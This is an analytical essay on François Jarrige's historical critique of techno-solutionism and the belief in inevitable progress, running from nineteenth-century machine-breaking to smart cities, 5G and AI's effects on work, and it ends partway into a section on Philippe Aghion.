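# François Jarrige's critique of techno-solutionism and of the belief in inevitable progress

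## Who is François Jarrige, and what does he mean by the ideology of progress?

François Jarrige is a French historian of industrial societies who has taught at the University of Burgundy, in Dijon, since 2010. He studies the conflicts that machines have caused since the late eighteenth century, and he uses this history to criticize today's ideology of progress, the belief that technical change is inevitable, cumulative and good for society, so that people can only adapt to it. The belief appears in the French saying *On n'arrête pas le progrès* ("You can't stop progress"). Jarrige answers that people have always argued over technologies and have sometimes refused them, and that the saying hides those choices by making one outcome look like the only possible one. He began with textile machinery and has since extended the criticism to digital technology and artificial intelligence.

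### The historian and his books

Jarrige came to the subject by studying machine-breaking. According to the curriculum vitae published by his research laboratory, LIR3S, he defended a thesis at the University of Paris 1 in 2007 on machine-breaking in France, England and Belgium between 1780 and 1860. Its title, *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* ("In the time of the arm-killers"), refers to machines that put labourers, or "arms", out of work. Eric Hobsbawm, the British historian who had written about machine-breakers in 1952, sat on the jury. The thesis became a book in 2009.

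The best-known machine-breakers are the Luddites, English textile workers who attacked their employers' machines from 1811 and signed their letters of protest with the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. "Luddism" long meant reactionary behaviour. In *De l'innovation héroïque au Technocène*, Jarrige (2019) describes how its meaning shifted from the 1970s, when British and North American social historians began to read the attacks as a legitimate popular response to harsher exploitation. The word now also refers to organised resistance to a technology. Jarrige's own work belongs to that revision, and a reviewer for the French online magazine La Vie des idées (2010) saw it as part of a wider effort to write the history of invention as political history.

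*Technocritiques* (2014) widened the field from workers to poets, socialists, philosophers and ecologists, and extended the history to the present. A 2016 paperback added an afterword, "Le fétichisme de la machine" ("The fetishism of the machine"). Simard (2016), in *François Jarrige. Technocritiques*, traces the word "technocritique" to the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy. It means criticism of particular technologies and of the power they carry, not rejection of technology as such, and it also names the French current that practises this criticism. The current is still active. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, reviews a new book by Irénée Régnauld, co-founder of the technocritical association Le Mouton numérique ("The digital sheep"), who keeps his distance from both the apostles of technology and those who would burn it all.

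In his later books, Jarrige turns towards the environment. He wrote a history of industrial pollution with Thomas Le Roux (2017) and a study of animals as engines (2023). In 2022 he published *On arrête (parfois) le progrès: Histoire et décroissance* ("We do (sometimes) stop progress: History and degrowth"). He used the main title again for an article in the magazine *L'Histoire* in June 2023.

Degrowth is a movement for a planned, democratic reduction of material production and consumption in rich countries. In *Décroissance choisie ou effondrement subi*, the economist Timothée Parrique (2022) proposes cutting SUVs, connected gadgets, advertising, and excessive flying and meat-eating, and wants people to decide together what is essential. In *Ouvrir la « boîte noire » de la croissance*, published in *Le Monde*, Jarrige (2021) describes degrowth more loosely, as an aspiration rather than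 a precise programme or even a theory. He calls the word a *mot-obus*, a verbal shell fired at the dominant ideology. He adds that "growth" was originally a term from biology and became the main goal of public policy only in the twentieth century. He treats progress the same way, asking when people adopted an idea that now passes for a fact of nature.

### Neutral, inevitable, and nothing to do but adapt

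One belief Jarrige attacks is that tools are neutral, and good or bad only depending on how people use them. In *Technocritiques*, he writes that techniques carry "trajectories, power relations, in a word domination" (p. 18). *À vos ordres Général Ludd ?*, a long Marxist review of the book in Contretemps, explains that he does not condemn technology in itself, since he places it at the heart of human activity. He argues that techniques help to structure social relations, sometimes irreversibly, as with nuclear power. As an example, he cites the historian David Noble's study of numerically controlled machine tools, which follow coded instructions, in American industry after 1945. In Jarrige's summary, Noble showed that the new processes served less to raise efficiency than to move power from skilled workers to white-collar staff. This happened without anyone misusing the machines, so the view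 that tools are neutral would miss it.

The ideology of progress also includes the belief that technical change is inevitable and follows a single line, with each invention replacing the last. Jarrige blames this belief partly on how people have written the history of technology. Nineteenth-century engineers, eager to justify the objects they had devoted their lives to, wrote it as a story of fortunate inventions and heroic inventors. Later historians kept studying the inventions that had succeeded, which made their success look inevitable. But Jarrige notes that in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, muscle still supplied more power than windmills, watermills and steam engines combined, and many trades were installing new horse-driven equipment while steam was supposedly replacing everything else.

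Jarrige concludes that rival groups negotiate a technology's trajectory, meaning the path it takes over time, including which designs people fund, spread, regulate or drop. His evidence about horses does not prove this on its own. He says that people turned to animals where streams were lacking or where steam seemed too costly and dangerous, and a believer in inevitable progress could call that a delay. The coexistence of these power sources shows that technology did not follow a single path. To show negotiation, he needs cases in which conflict changed the outcome, and those have to come from his histories of machine-breaking and abandoned technologies.

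If tools are neutral and their advance is inevitable, society can only adapt. In *Comment arrêter le progrès*, a 2016 review of *Technocritiques*, Mabi reports that Jarrige considers this rhetoric of adaptation a construction of "techno-optimists", who use it to dismiss their critics as reactionary or nostalgic. It puts the burden of proof on the weaver who objects to a loom rather than on the manufacturer who installs it.

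These beliefs explain where Jarrige draws his dividing line on page 12 of *Technocritiques*. On one side he puts people who regard techniques as neutral tools and technical progress as a dogma beyond question. On the other he puts people, himself included, who see instruments of power in techniques and therefore want to criticise them. This line does not separate friends of technology from its enemies, so a skilled artisan who loves machinery can be on the critical side. The Contretemps reviewer observes that many of the opponents in the book knew the techniques they rejected very well. Mabi gives the example of an airport, whose opponents may have nothing against it as such but still resist the model of economic development behind it.

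The line conflates two questions, whether techniques are neutral and whether they are inevitable. Someone can think that techniques are full of power and also that nobody can stop them, as the French theorist Jacques Ellul nearly did. Jarrige therefore has to argue against neutrality and inevitability separately.

Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social or ecological problems as technical ones that a new device or system will solve. Pajot (2025), in *Le solutionnisme technologique*, a study for the French foreign-policy institute Ifri, credits the researcher Evgeny Morozov with popularising the concept in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. An earlier, related idea is the "techno-fix" of Alvin Weinberg, a director of the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, who hoped in the 1960s to solve problems with technology while disturbing people's habits and social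 norms as little as possible. Pajot considers today's version, led by private companies, more ambitious because it aims to transform society. He adds that its promoters start with a solution and then look for a problem, as with internet-connected refrigerators. He traces techno-solutionism to the nineteenth-century religion of progress and argues that it assumes technology is neutral, which ties it closely to what Jarrige attacks. Jarrige himself uses the term for promises that proponents keep renewing even as the damage done by large technical systems becomes obvious.

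*Pour une critique raisonnée de la technique et de l'internet* accepts "solutionism" as a useful lens but calls it incomplete and ideological. It warns that in the press the term becomes a refrain about the evils of the internet, at the expense of closer thought. Critics who apply the label to a device still need to show that it will fail.

### How the belief took hold

In *Technocritiques*, Jarrige divides the history of the ideology into three periods, which the Contretemps reviewer describes in detail. Jarrige starts with industry because he thinks there was little to resist before it. A pre-industrial tool extended its user's hand and skill (p. 28), whereas the industrial machine took control away from its operator.

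Between 1800 and 1850, textile workers, printers, tailors and hatters attacked machines. Jarrige reads their revolts as attempts to defend another way of producing, with skilled labour and small, adaptable equipment. People did not yet see technical progress as self-evident, and early socialists helped to make it seem so. Followers of Charles Fourier and others worried about machines but expected cooperative ownership to solve the problems they caused, which made it easier to think of the machines themselves as neutral.

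After 1850, criticism of machines lost its legitimacy (p. 68), and workers who wanted to be heard had to phrase their protests in the language of progress. Jarrige identifies three traits in this language: an evolutionary view of history, the equation of technical progress with social progress, and the separation of techniques from their effects. Popular science and republican schools spread this language in France. Colonial administrators blamed the destruction of local production on the supposed technical incapacity of the colonised.

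Unions are a large part of his explanation. They came to see technology as a neutral instrument for the working class to take over, not as the cause of misery (p. 155), and they bargained for wages, shorter hours and better conditions instead of fighting mechanisation. Mabi calls their role decisive in channelling opposition. The Contretemps reviewer senses regret in Jarrige's account of that role. Yet workers got something in exchange, since Mabi notes that safety standards and insurance improved in the same period. Whether they gave up a real alternative depends on how viable the artisans' way of producing still was.

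The slogan belongs to this second period. In 2021 Jarrige published an article on "On n'arrête pas le progrès" in the first issue of *Brasero*, a "review of counter-history". In the subtitle, as LIR3S lists it, he calls the saying a modern myth invented before 1914. His other writings describe some elements of such a myth. One was the heroic inventor. In *Les inventeurs, héros déchus du progrès technique*, Jarrige (2008) reviews the historian Christine MacLeod's account of how nineteenth-century Britons glorified James Watt and George Stephenson as the embodiment of progress, before the anonymous scientist replaced the inventor and the image of the sorcerer's apprentice brought doubt. Another was the foolish opponent. In an endnote to the 2016 edition of *Technocritiques*, Jarrige refers readers to work that dismantles the "myth" of opposition to the railways and examines how people still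 use it. By the eve of the First World War, he writes, the enthusiasts had drowned out the reluctant (p. 133).

According to a reviewer for La Vie des idées (2015), *La modernité désenchantée* (2015), by Jarrige and his fellow historian Emmanuel Fureix, stresses that the nineteenth century's idea of progress inspired worry as well as faith. The First World War revived these doubts, and in the 1930s writers as different as Lewis Mumford and Simone Weil spoke of a crisis of industrial civilisation.

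The Second World War ended that debate. Governments paid farmers to mechanise, factories automated, and criticism was left to isolated thinkers such as Hannah Arendt and Ivan Illich. It reached the public again only around 1968 and in the 1970s, with the Vietnam War, oil spills and nuclear incidents. Jarrige sees another "return to order" (p. 288) in the 1980s, when computing seemed to promise an immaterial economy and officials recast ecological criticism as "sustainable development". Consensus conferences followed, at which citizens discuss a technology on terms others have already set. Jarrige thinks these absorb protest, and he sympathises more with groups that refuse to take part, such as the Grenoble collective Pièces et main d'œuvre, which disrupted a public debate on nanotechnology.

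Mabi finds Jarrige's account of this last period the thinnest. He doubts that hackers are the new Luddites, and he suspects Jarrige of passing over differences between movements to keep the story coherent. The suspicion is fair, since opponents of surveillance or pollution often object to consequences that have little to do with machinery itself. This objection weakens the claim that a single tradition runs from 1811 to now much more than it weakens the claim that the belief in inevitable progress has a history.

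### Keeping the word "progress"

Jarrige still wants to keep the idea of progress. On pages 348 and 349 of *Technocritiques*, he writes that people must "save progress from its progressive illusions", because only the prospect of some progress can move them to act. But in his view they must separate progress from technical change, which can no longer be the sole measure of a society's happiness.

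In *Quel progrès ?*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg distinguishes progress, which implies a goal, from change, which merely happens. He recalls that American social scientists in the 1950s measured social advance by energy consumption per person, so burning more fuel was progress by definition, whereas today people count the fuel they save. The same machines can serve either goal. In these terms, Jarrige's complaint is that industrial societies substituted technical change for the goal and then stopped asking what the goal was.

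Jarrige wants to keep the concept of progress, as does the German philosopher Rahel Jaeggi. According to a reviewer for La Vie des idées (2026), she tries to free it of metaphysical and ideological assumptions so that it can serve social criticism again. Jarrige comes to his position as a historian. He wants societies to debate technologies before adopting them, which Simard describes as a politics of technological choices, and the choices he proposes include "inaction and slowing down" (p. 349). By his definition, a society could count a decision not to build something as progress.

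## What does history show about stopping or redirecting a technology?

Opposition can delay the adoption of a loom, cancel a dam, get an insecticide banned or change the whole direction of technological development. The first three are compatible with a belief in inevitable progress, since technology in general continues to advance. Only a change of direction would refute the belief outright. Jarrige uses examples of all four, and machine-breaking, which he has studied longest, mostly caused delays.

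### Machine-breaking as negotiation

On 26 February 1819 a crowd in Vienne, a wool town south of Lyon, attacked a new shearing machine as it arrived and threw parts of it into the river Gère. Shearers were skilled workers who finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised fibres with heavy hand shears. A few men tending the machine could now do this work. "Se soulever contre l'innovation ?" ("Rising up against innovation?"), a 2024 article that Jarrige (2025) lists among his publications, is about the riot. Mechanical shearing became normal in the French wool trade over the following decades, so the riot at most delayed it.

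French workers in other trades also used political upheaval to attack machines. On 29 July 1830, during the revolution that overthrew Charles X, thirty printers broke into the royal printing works in Paris. According to the reference site History of Information, they destroyed or damaged all five of its printing machines, installed only a few months earlier. On 28 February 1848, the town authorities of Romilly-sur-Seine, a small hosiery town in Champagne, were walking the streets to announce the new Republic when a crowd attacked the circular looms. *Dire le refus des machines* (Jarrige, 2009) opens with that scene but focuses more on the petitions that workers sent to the government that year. Jarrige argues that by 1848 it had become almost impossible to reject machines openly, so workers and their spokesmen looked for ways to regulate them and soften their effects. British workers had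 already petitioned Parliament to tax machines in the early 1830s.

Jarrige argues from such episodes that industrialisation was a negotiation. *Au temps des « tueuses de bras »* (2009) describes the birth of industrial society as a permanent confrontation between rival practices and ideas of the future. He used the phrase "sociotechnical negotiations" in the subtitle of a comparative study of wool shearers across Europe, *Les tondeurs européens à l'épreuve des mécaniques* (2012). A manufacturer who wanted a machine had to reckon with workers who might burn it, a mayor who might not protect it and a government that might not send troops. Any of them could affect when the machine arrived, where it was installed and what its operators earned.

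Before Jarrige, Eric Hobsbawm described some machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". In his account, workers often smashed equipment to pressure an employer, much as later workers went on strike, and did not necessarily object to the equipment itself. Jarrige sees more opposition to the machines themselves. A reviewer of his 2009 book for La Vie des idées writes that the riots reflected a culture of work and an ideal of autonomy that machinery threatened. The reviewer adds that historians long dismissed artisans as bound by routine and incapable of innovation, and credited engineers, scientists and industrialists with technical progress.

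However, the word "negotiation" can be too broad. If it covers every clash, including those that soldiers end, then no case could show that owners simply imposed their machines. To test the thesis, we can ask whether a protest changed a machine's design, or when, where or on what terms it came into use. In 1792, for example, handloom weavers in Manchester burned down a factory that held 24 of Edmund Cartwright's power looms. Local manufacturers were slow to try again. The fire may have deterred them, but the early power looms also worked badly, which could also explain the delay.

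### The threshing machines of 1830

England's threshing machines provide a better test, because economists have data on where the machines were and where people rioted. Labourers threshed by hand, separating grain from straw, until the end of the eighteenth century. It was the main source of work in the countryside during the winter, when other jobs were hardest to find. Machines spread from the Napoleonic Wars onwards. In a passage quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2019), the economists Bruno Caprettini and Joachim Voth explain that a horse-driven or water-powered thresher could finish in weeks a task that had kept workers busy for months.

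Labourers in Kent began breaking machines in the late summer of 1830, and the riots spread across much of England. Protesters signed threatening letters with the invented name "Captain Swing". The American Economic Association counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including machine-breaking, arson, looting and attacks on authorities. The courts tried nearly 2,000 people. Nineteen were hanged and about 500 were sent to penal colonies in Australia.

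The machines were not the only grievance. The harvest had been poor, news had arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, and enclosure, the consolidation of land into larger private farms, had cut many labourers off from common land. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of the machines. They used newspaper advertisements that mentioned threshing machines to map where farmers had adopted them, and found that riots were more common in those places.

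That correlation could overstate or understate the machines' effect. Perhaps the farmers who bought machines also paid badly, and labourers rioted over pay. Or perhaps farmers who expected trouble avoided the machines, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the share of heavy soil in each parish as an instrumental variable, meaning something that influences whether farmers adopt a machine but should not influence rioting in any other way. Heavy soil suits wheat, the main crop that the machines threshed. They predicted adoption from soil alone and found that riots were more frequent where predicted adoption was higher. They conclude that threshing machines were an important cause of the unrest.

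The result depends on soil being connected with riots only through the machines. One could object that wheat districts also had many labourers on seasonal wages, who might have rioted anyway in a bad year. But the data also fit the economists' explanation in another way, since machines led to less rioting where labourers could find other jobs and more where enclosure had already impoverished them.

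These estimates measure the effect of machines on unrest, but Jarrige's argument depends on the effect of unrest on machines. In *Captain Swing* (1969), Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged that threshing machines did not return on their former scale after the riots. They considered the farm labourers, who had no organisation, the most effective machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. Some farmers had put their machines away before anyone attacked them, and some magistrates had advised them to do so. By the 1850s, however, contractors were hauling steam-powered threshers from farm to farm. The riots probably delayed mechanised threshing by a decade or two in the worst-affected counties, which was a long time for labourers who needed winter wages.

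Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, argues that English machine-breakers between 1811 and 1830 tended to oppose what machinery did to labour and society, not innovation in general. This supports Jarrige against people who use "Luddite" to mean an enemy of everything new. It also complicates his emphasis on autonomy, because the farm labourers may have wanted little more than another job. If so, their complaint was mainly about income. The defence of a craft fits the shearers and printers better than men who had spent their winters threshing grain by hand.

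### Horses, windmills and the fuels that lost

Jarrige's work on energy comes closer to the question of whole technological trajectories. He has written about horse gins, in which animals walk in a circle to turn a shaft, and lists studies of gins that pumped water in Paris until 1850, boats propelled by horses walking on board, and animal engines on French farms in the early twentieth century. These engines were used alongside steam for a long time, but farmers could keep using horses without anyone stopping steam. Animal engines were also not always a gentler alternative to the machines that workers feared, since many of the threshing machines that English labourers smashed in 1830 were powered by horses.

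*Face à la puissance* (2020), a collection that Jarrige edited with the historian Alexis Vrignon, follows alternative energy sources from the mid-eighteenth century to the present. In the review *De quel bois se chauffer*, Bérard describes all the attempts to use them as abortive. The number of windmills crushing oilseeds around Lille peaked in the 1840s, and although their owners kept improving them, only several dozen were still running thirty years later. French and Austrian ironmasters tried to preserve wood-fired ironmaking until cheaper transport and freer trade gave coal the advantage. In the early twentieth century, French winegrowers with surplus wine took an interest in alcohol as a motor fuel, but lost interest once the glut of 1907 had passed.

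Some of these defeats had political causes. In the United States, policies that connected homes to the electricity grid pushed solar water heaters aside. French researchers worked on wind turbines under the Vichy regime, but after the war the state kept only small ones, for Algeria. Coal's advantage was only partly technical. Bérard explains that factory owners with steam engines no longer depended on a river's flow or on the workers who lived beside it, so they could run their works steadily and make labourers compete for jobs. Jarrige and Vrignon conclude that understanding an energy source requires understanding the balance of power in the society that uses it.

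The cases support that conclusion. They do not show that people on the losing side of the balance can change a trajectory. One reason is that a book about alternative energies collects the ones that lost, since an energy source that wins is no longer an alternative. At least one case is a partial exception. In the Pays d'Olmes, in the foothills of the Pyrenees, water power and later hydroelectricity kept a comb industry of small workshops going after the First World War. It was a niche in an economy that ran on coal and then oil, but it shows that small-scale production could last.

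Bérard values the failures as possibilities that later generations can take up again. Solar power supports this view. It was marginal for more than a century, and in the first half of 2025 renewable sources generated more of the world's electricity than coal for the first time. Government subsidies and cheaper manufacturing contributed more to this than the earlier experimenters did. But the world has so far added new energy sources without giving up the old ones, which is one of the book's themes. Between 1971 and 2016, despite constant talk about saving energy, primary energy production grew two and a half times. Coal use was still close to its record in 2025. A change of trajectory would require it to fall, which more solar panels do not guarantee.

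### Abandoned technologies

Jarrige has stronger evidence in what he calls disinvention, the abandonment of a technology once used or celebrated. On page 349 of *Technocritiques*, he notes that history is full of machines hailed as revolutionary and then forgotten. He adds that even supersonic aircraft, asbestos, DDT and CFCs were eventually outlawed.

The four examples are less alike than his list suggests. CFCs, the chemicals in older refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer, are the clearest success. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and almost all production has ended worldwide. France banned asbestos in 1997 and many other countries have done the same, but mines in Russia, Kazakhstan and elsewhere still produce more than a million tonnes a year. A 2001 international convention restricts the insecticide DDT to the control of disease-carrying insects, such as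 malaria mosquitoes. Supersonic airliners were restricted rather than "outlawed". The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which badly hurt Concorde's prospects, but the aircraft flew across the Atlantic until its airlines retired it in 2003 for commercial reasons. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the American aviation regulator to lift the overland ban, and several companies hope to build new supersonic jets.

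Three of these cases therefore support the claim that governments can ban or restrict a product after it has spread, and Concorde shows that an advanced machine can disappear for lack of customers. None changed a technology's whole trajectory. People kept their refrigerators, with different chemicals inside, and airlines kept expanding with slower planes. The bans also depended on a specific harm that scientists could measure and, in most uses, a substitute that industry could sell, neither of which machine-breakers ever had. We can learn little from these bans about a technology whose harms are diffuse and whose users have no replacement.

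Cancelled projects are a different matter again, because opponents need to win in only one place. Mabi gives the example of a planned dam at Sivens, in south-west France, where protesters occupied the site as a *zone à défendre* ("zone to defend") to block construction. He thinks such occupations can make a decision reversible, though he calls the Sivens case tragic. A gendarme's grenade killed a young protester, Rémi Fraisse, in October 2014, and the authorities abandoned the project the following year. Jarrige has studied a quieter cancellation, that of a motor-racing circuit in the Morvan hills of Burgundy, which its promoters proposed in 1907 and had given up by 1909. After both cancellations, France continued to build dams and racetracks elsewhere.

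One reader of *Technocritiques* has called nuclear power a technology in the course of "disinvention", pointing to the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and to the abandonment of France's fast-breeder reactors, which were supposed to produce more fuel than they consumed. France did cancel the breeders, but the claim is now a poor description of nuclear power in general. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and Taiwan closed its last one in May 2025, but in the same month Belgium repealed its law on phasing nuclear power out. France is planning six new reactors. Worldwide, reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2024, according to the World Nuclear Association, and more than sixty others were under construction in 2025. Even so, nuclear power's share of the world's electricity has fallen by about half since the 1990s. Protest and accidents helped to delay its growth for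 a long time, and a few countries have given it up, but governments have already reversed part of this retreat.

### Resistance and growth

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, also takes resistance seriously, but he sees it mainly as a danger. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990) and *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he argues that new techniques always create losers, and that people who cannot beat a technique in the market try to stop it by other means, such as guild rules, laws or violence. He thinks this resistance helps explain why bursts of invention in earlier societies tended to fade. Britain industrialised first partly because its government sided with the innovators. Parliament made destroying mills a capital crime in 1769, repealed old restrictions on machinery in the wool trade in 1809, and sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites.

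Mokyr and Jarrige both treat the adoption of machinery as a political outcome that could have gone the other way. Parliament used the death penalty to protect machines, which would have been unnecessary if machinery advanced by itself. Mokyr's account therefore undermines the slogan "You can't stop progress" almost as much as Jarrige's does. But Mokyr draws the opposite lesson, that societies can stop progress and become poorer for it.

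Mokyr and Jarrige differ over what would have happened if resistance had succeeded more often. Mokyr can point to the enormous rise in living standards since 1800, which few people would give up. Jarrige can reply that this rise benefited the weavers' descendants but did little for the weavers themselves, since British wages rose slowly until the 1840s, and that it caused pollution that still harms later generations. He also denies that the choice was between the factory and stagnation, because he thinks the machine-breakers were defending another way of producing. The case of the comb-makers of the Pays d'Olmes suggests that this other way could survive in one trade and one valley. To answer Mokyr, Jarrige would need to show that it could have clothed and fed a growing population, and his cases are too small to show that.

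### Weavers and hackers

Clément Mabi accepts that Jarrige has shown that no innovation is inevitable, and that each faces conflicts whose outcome is uncertain at the time. But he doubts, with good reason, that hackers are the new Luddites. Yorkshire cloth-finishers broke machines to protect their existing trade. Many hackers love computers, spend their lives improving them, and object to the companies and governments that control them. Movements against surveillance or pollution may resemble the Luddites even less, since they oppose the effects of technology more than the machines themselves.

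Jarrige's work offers a reply. He says on page 15 of *Technocritiques* that criticism of techniques has taken many forms, in different groups and languages, so he never claimed that the critics were alike. They share the belief that a technique distributes power and that people may therefore contest it. By that test, both hackers and the skilled printers who wanted a say over the press belong to the tradition. Griffin's account of the English riots also supports this reply, because if the original Luddites objected to the effects of machines on labour, then objecting to effects does not exclude a movement from the tradition.

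The reply works as a definition, but it is too broad to help predict who is likely to win, since it covers weavers, hackers and the campaigners who got asbestos banned. The weavers had hammers and faced soldiers, while the asbestos campaigners had medical evidence, courts and a parliament that could pass a law. A group that wants to stop a technology today would learn more from asking which of those resources it has than from knowing that it belongs to a tradition two centuries old.

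## Why does he doubt that digital technology and AI will solve social and ecological problems?

Jarrige's main objection to digital solutions is that the promise of a device lets officials and companies avoid a political decision, such as how much energy a city should use or who should control a workplace. This objection would hold even if every device worked. He also argues that digital technology consumes too much and that AI makes work worse. Those claims need their own evidence, and recent progress in AI has weakened part of his argument about work.

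### Robots and smart cities

In the spring of 2017, while French presidential candidates were debating a tax on robots, Jarrige published "Promesses robotiques et liquidation du politique" ("Robotic promises and the liquidation of politics") in the journal *Esprit*. According to Rolland-Villemot's summary in *Le problème technique, Esprit, n° 433, mars-avril 2017* (2018), he argues that the desire for robots makes up for a lack of political ideas, and that the obsession with innovation then helps to liquidate politics. To take an invented example, a government that expects robots to look after the elderly can put off deciding how many carers to employ and what to pay them.

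Jarrige developed this argument further for smart cities, which use sensors, cameras and large amounts of data to manage traffic, lighting, energy and waste. In *Regard critique sur la Smart city*, a revision of his early 2020 text "L'impasse des smart cities" ("The dead end of smart cities"), Jarrige (2024) traces the idea to companies in search of customers. IBM wanted to restore its profits in the 1990s and identified cities as a huge potential market. In 2005 Bill Clinton's foundation challenged Cisco, which makes network equipment, to find ways of reducing congestion and carbon emissions, and Cisco began selling the results in 2010. Jarrige concludes that smart cities are a marketing invention. That may be true, but we can't judge whether a product works from its origin, since companies marketed electric lighting too.

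His best example is Dijon, where he teaches. In 2017 the authorities gave Bouygues, Suez, Capgemini and a subsidiary of the electricity company EDF a twelve-year contract to build and run one control centre for the public equipment of 24 communes. The centre opened in April 2019 and was meant to combine the municipal police, video surveillance, traffic control, snow clearance and the town hall's telephone service. Energy savings and sales of data were supposed to repay the estimated cost of over €100 million. The metropolitan authority and the companies helped to fund a chair in smart cities at the University of Burgundy. Jarrige writes that the stakes made any criticism unthinkable, but this is an exaggeration, since he was criticising the project while employed there.

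Officials planning a smart city start with a real problem, such as the energy a city wastes, and companies offer to solve it with better information. Promoters such as the American forecaster Jeremy Rifkin then describe the smart city as inevitable, so people discuss how to install it and adapt to it, not whether to have it. Dijon's authorities presented their project as collaborative, but Jarrige expects residents of such cities to give their views on the colour of the walls or the position of car parks while investment decisions still come from above. Nobody has asked them whether the city should stop growing. He would prefer a smaller city with more neighbourhood life and less consumption, waste and travel, and he calls smart-city projects a diversion from the urgent measures this would require.

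The Dijon contract is good evidence about who controls public equipment, since four companies will run it for twelve years, the length of two municipal terms. It is weaker evidence that the technology diverts the city from other measures. A city can dim its street lamps at night and also build fewer roads, so Jarrige would need to show that Dijon dropped or delayed some other measure because of the control centre. He also gives no figures for the energy the centre saved. Dijon cannot represent every city either. Courmont and Vincent find no uniform model in France, because the roles of public authorities and private companies differ from place to place.

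He is more worried about surveillance. Cameras in Singapore already follow people's movements and record behaviour that the authorities consider deviant, and Copenhagen uses sensors to manage bins, parking and lighting in the name of ecology. Jarrige fears that environmental goals will become a cover for social control. He weakens the point by saying that China's social credit system gives citizens a score for their opinions and behaviour, when China has no single national score. But his fear does not depend on that example, because a sensor used to control street lighting can also record that somebody walked past.

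### Oil lamps and 5G

The argument reached a wider public in September 2020, when France was about to auction frequencies for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks. About seventy mayors and members of parliament, mostly from left-wing and green parties, had asked for a moratorium, as had the Citizens' Convention for Climate, a group of 150 people chosen by lot. On 14 September President Macron replied that France was the country of the Enlightenment and of innovation. He mocked people who wanted to go back to "the oil lamp" and doubted that an "Amish model" could solve today's ecological problems. The Grenoble collective Pièces et main d'œuvre quotes the passage in its *Lettre à mes « amish » de PMO*.

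Jarrige answered ten days later in the online newspaper AOC, in an article whose title calls Macron "trapped by technosolutionism". The title of an interview he gave to the magazine *Politis* the same week, which LIR3S lists among his publications, states his objection that the technical illusion is a way of not thinking about the root of problems. Macron's remark shows how this can happen, because his opponents had asked for time and a debate, and he offered them a choice between 5G and the nineteenth century. The 5G auction began on 29 September.

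The oil lamp was also a poor symbol of stagnation. Bérard reports that the collection on alternative energies Jarrige co-edited describes how people kept improving the lamp, for example with a hollow cylindrical wick and a glass chimney. Macron did have a point, though, because a moratorium on 5G would not have reduced existing emissions, and people who want to use less energy still have to say where the reductions will come from.

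In 2021 Jarrige published "Mirages du technosolutionnisme" in a collection on neoliberal France and "A Genealogy of Technocritics" in *AI and Law*, whose editor, Benyekhlef (2021), argues that the status a society gives to technology affects how it writes and applies its rules. Promises about a technology can have this effect long before the technology exists. Loute (2026), in *Critique de l’éthique au futur*, treats technoscientific promises as strategies for capturing resources and influencing public policy, which fits Jarrige's account of the smart city well. For example, a mayor may sign a contract because of expected savings and spend the money before finding that the savings don't appear.

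### Augmented Taylorism

Jarrige discusses AI at greater length in *Le travail au temps de l'IA*, a November 2025 review of *Un taylorisme augmenté* ("An augmented Taylorism") by Juan Sebastián Carbonell, a sociologist who began by studying workers at a car factory in Mulhouse. Taylorism is the American engineer Frederick Taylor's method of dividing jobs into small standard tasks for managers to plan and time. Carbonell argues that companies now use AI to do the same to skilled occupations, including journalism, cancer medicine and translation. In his opinion, AI degrades work at every level of qualification (p. 72). He rejects the views that it makes workers more skilled and that it splits the labour market into good and bad jobs.

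Translators are his clearest example. They used to write the text themselves, but now they correct a machine's draft. The job still exists, but it is more tedious and less secure, and the translator has lost control of the "creative gesture" (p. 124). Carbonell calls this "machinic dispossession". He does not expect machines to abolish employment, and a chapter of his earlier book *Le futur du travail* (2022) is titled "La fin du travail n'aura pas lieu" ("The end of work will not happen"). AI also creates work that its users rarely see. Jarrige compares Carbonell with the sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has described the underpaid people, mostly in poorer countries, who label images and moderate content. Writers, artists and scientists contribute too, because AI companies train models on their works, even copyrighted ones.

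Jarrige agrees with most of this and likens it to David Noble's history of machine tools. He adds that "AI" covers several rival technical approaches. In symbolic AI, programmers write the rules, while connectionist systems, such as today's chatbots, learn patterns from data. Their rivalry is a reason to doubt that AI had to take its present form, though connectionist systems may also have won because they worked better.

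His strongest complaint is about what he calls a new fatalism. He says large companies, schools and public administrations are adopting AI as if they had no choice, and that nobody may object or express doubts. He had made a similar complaint about schools before chatbots arrived, and in 2019 he co-edited a collection of criticisms of digital education. These institutions also face plenty of outside pressure to adopt AI. In *La sommation technologique*, Regnauld (2026) describes US Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the February 2025 Paris AI summit as a summons to fall in line, and Pajot regards techno-solutionism as the creed shared by most of the American technology elite.

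But people do object, and Jarrige gives examples. Associations were calling for the refusal of AI before the French municipal elections, and academics in the Netherlands had signed an open letter against its uncritical adoption in universities. His own profession seems to allow objections but give them little influence. In November 2026 H2C's *Ce que l’IA fait à l’histoire* (2026), an announcement by an association of historians, presented a meeting at the Collège de France on AI and historical research. It described political, economic and ecological objections as legitimate, but gave priority to the experiences of historians who use AI.

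Carbonell ends his book by calling for a Luddite revival. Jarrige welcomes this and places it among similar appeals, including the historian David Edgerton's 2011 article in *Nature*, "In praise of Luddism", which urged scientists to abandon useless research. He regrets, however, that Carbonell did not investigate how people already resist AI in offices, factories, schools and unions, or how its promoters get it into organisations. This gap is serious because without such research we cannot know whether workers who dislike AI want to ban it, choose when they use it, or earn more from it.

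### The case for welcoming AI

Jarrige singles out the economist Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize with Joel Mokyr and Peter Howitt. He accuses Aghion of wanting to remove every restraint on AI in the name of progress and competitiveness, and of ignoring its environmental and political consequences.

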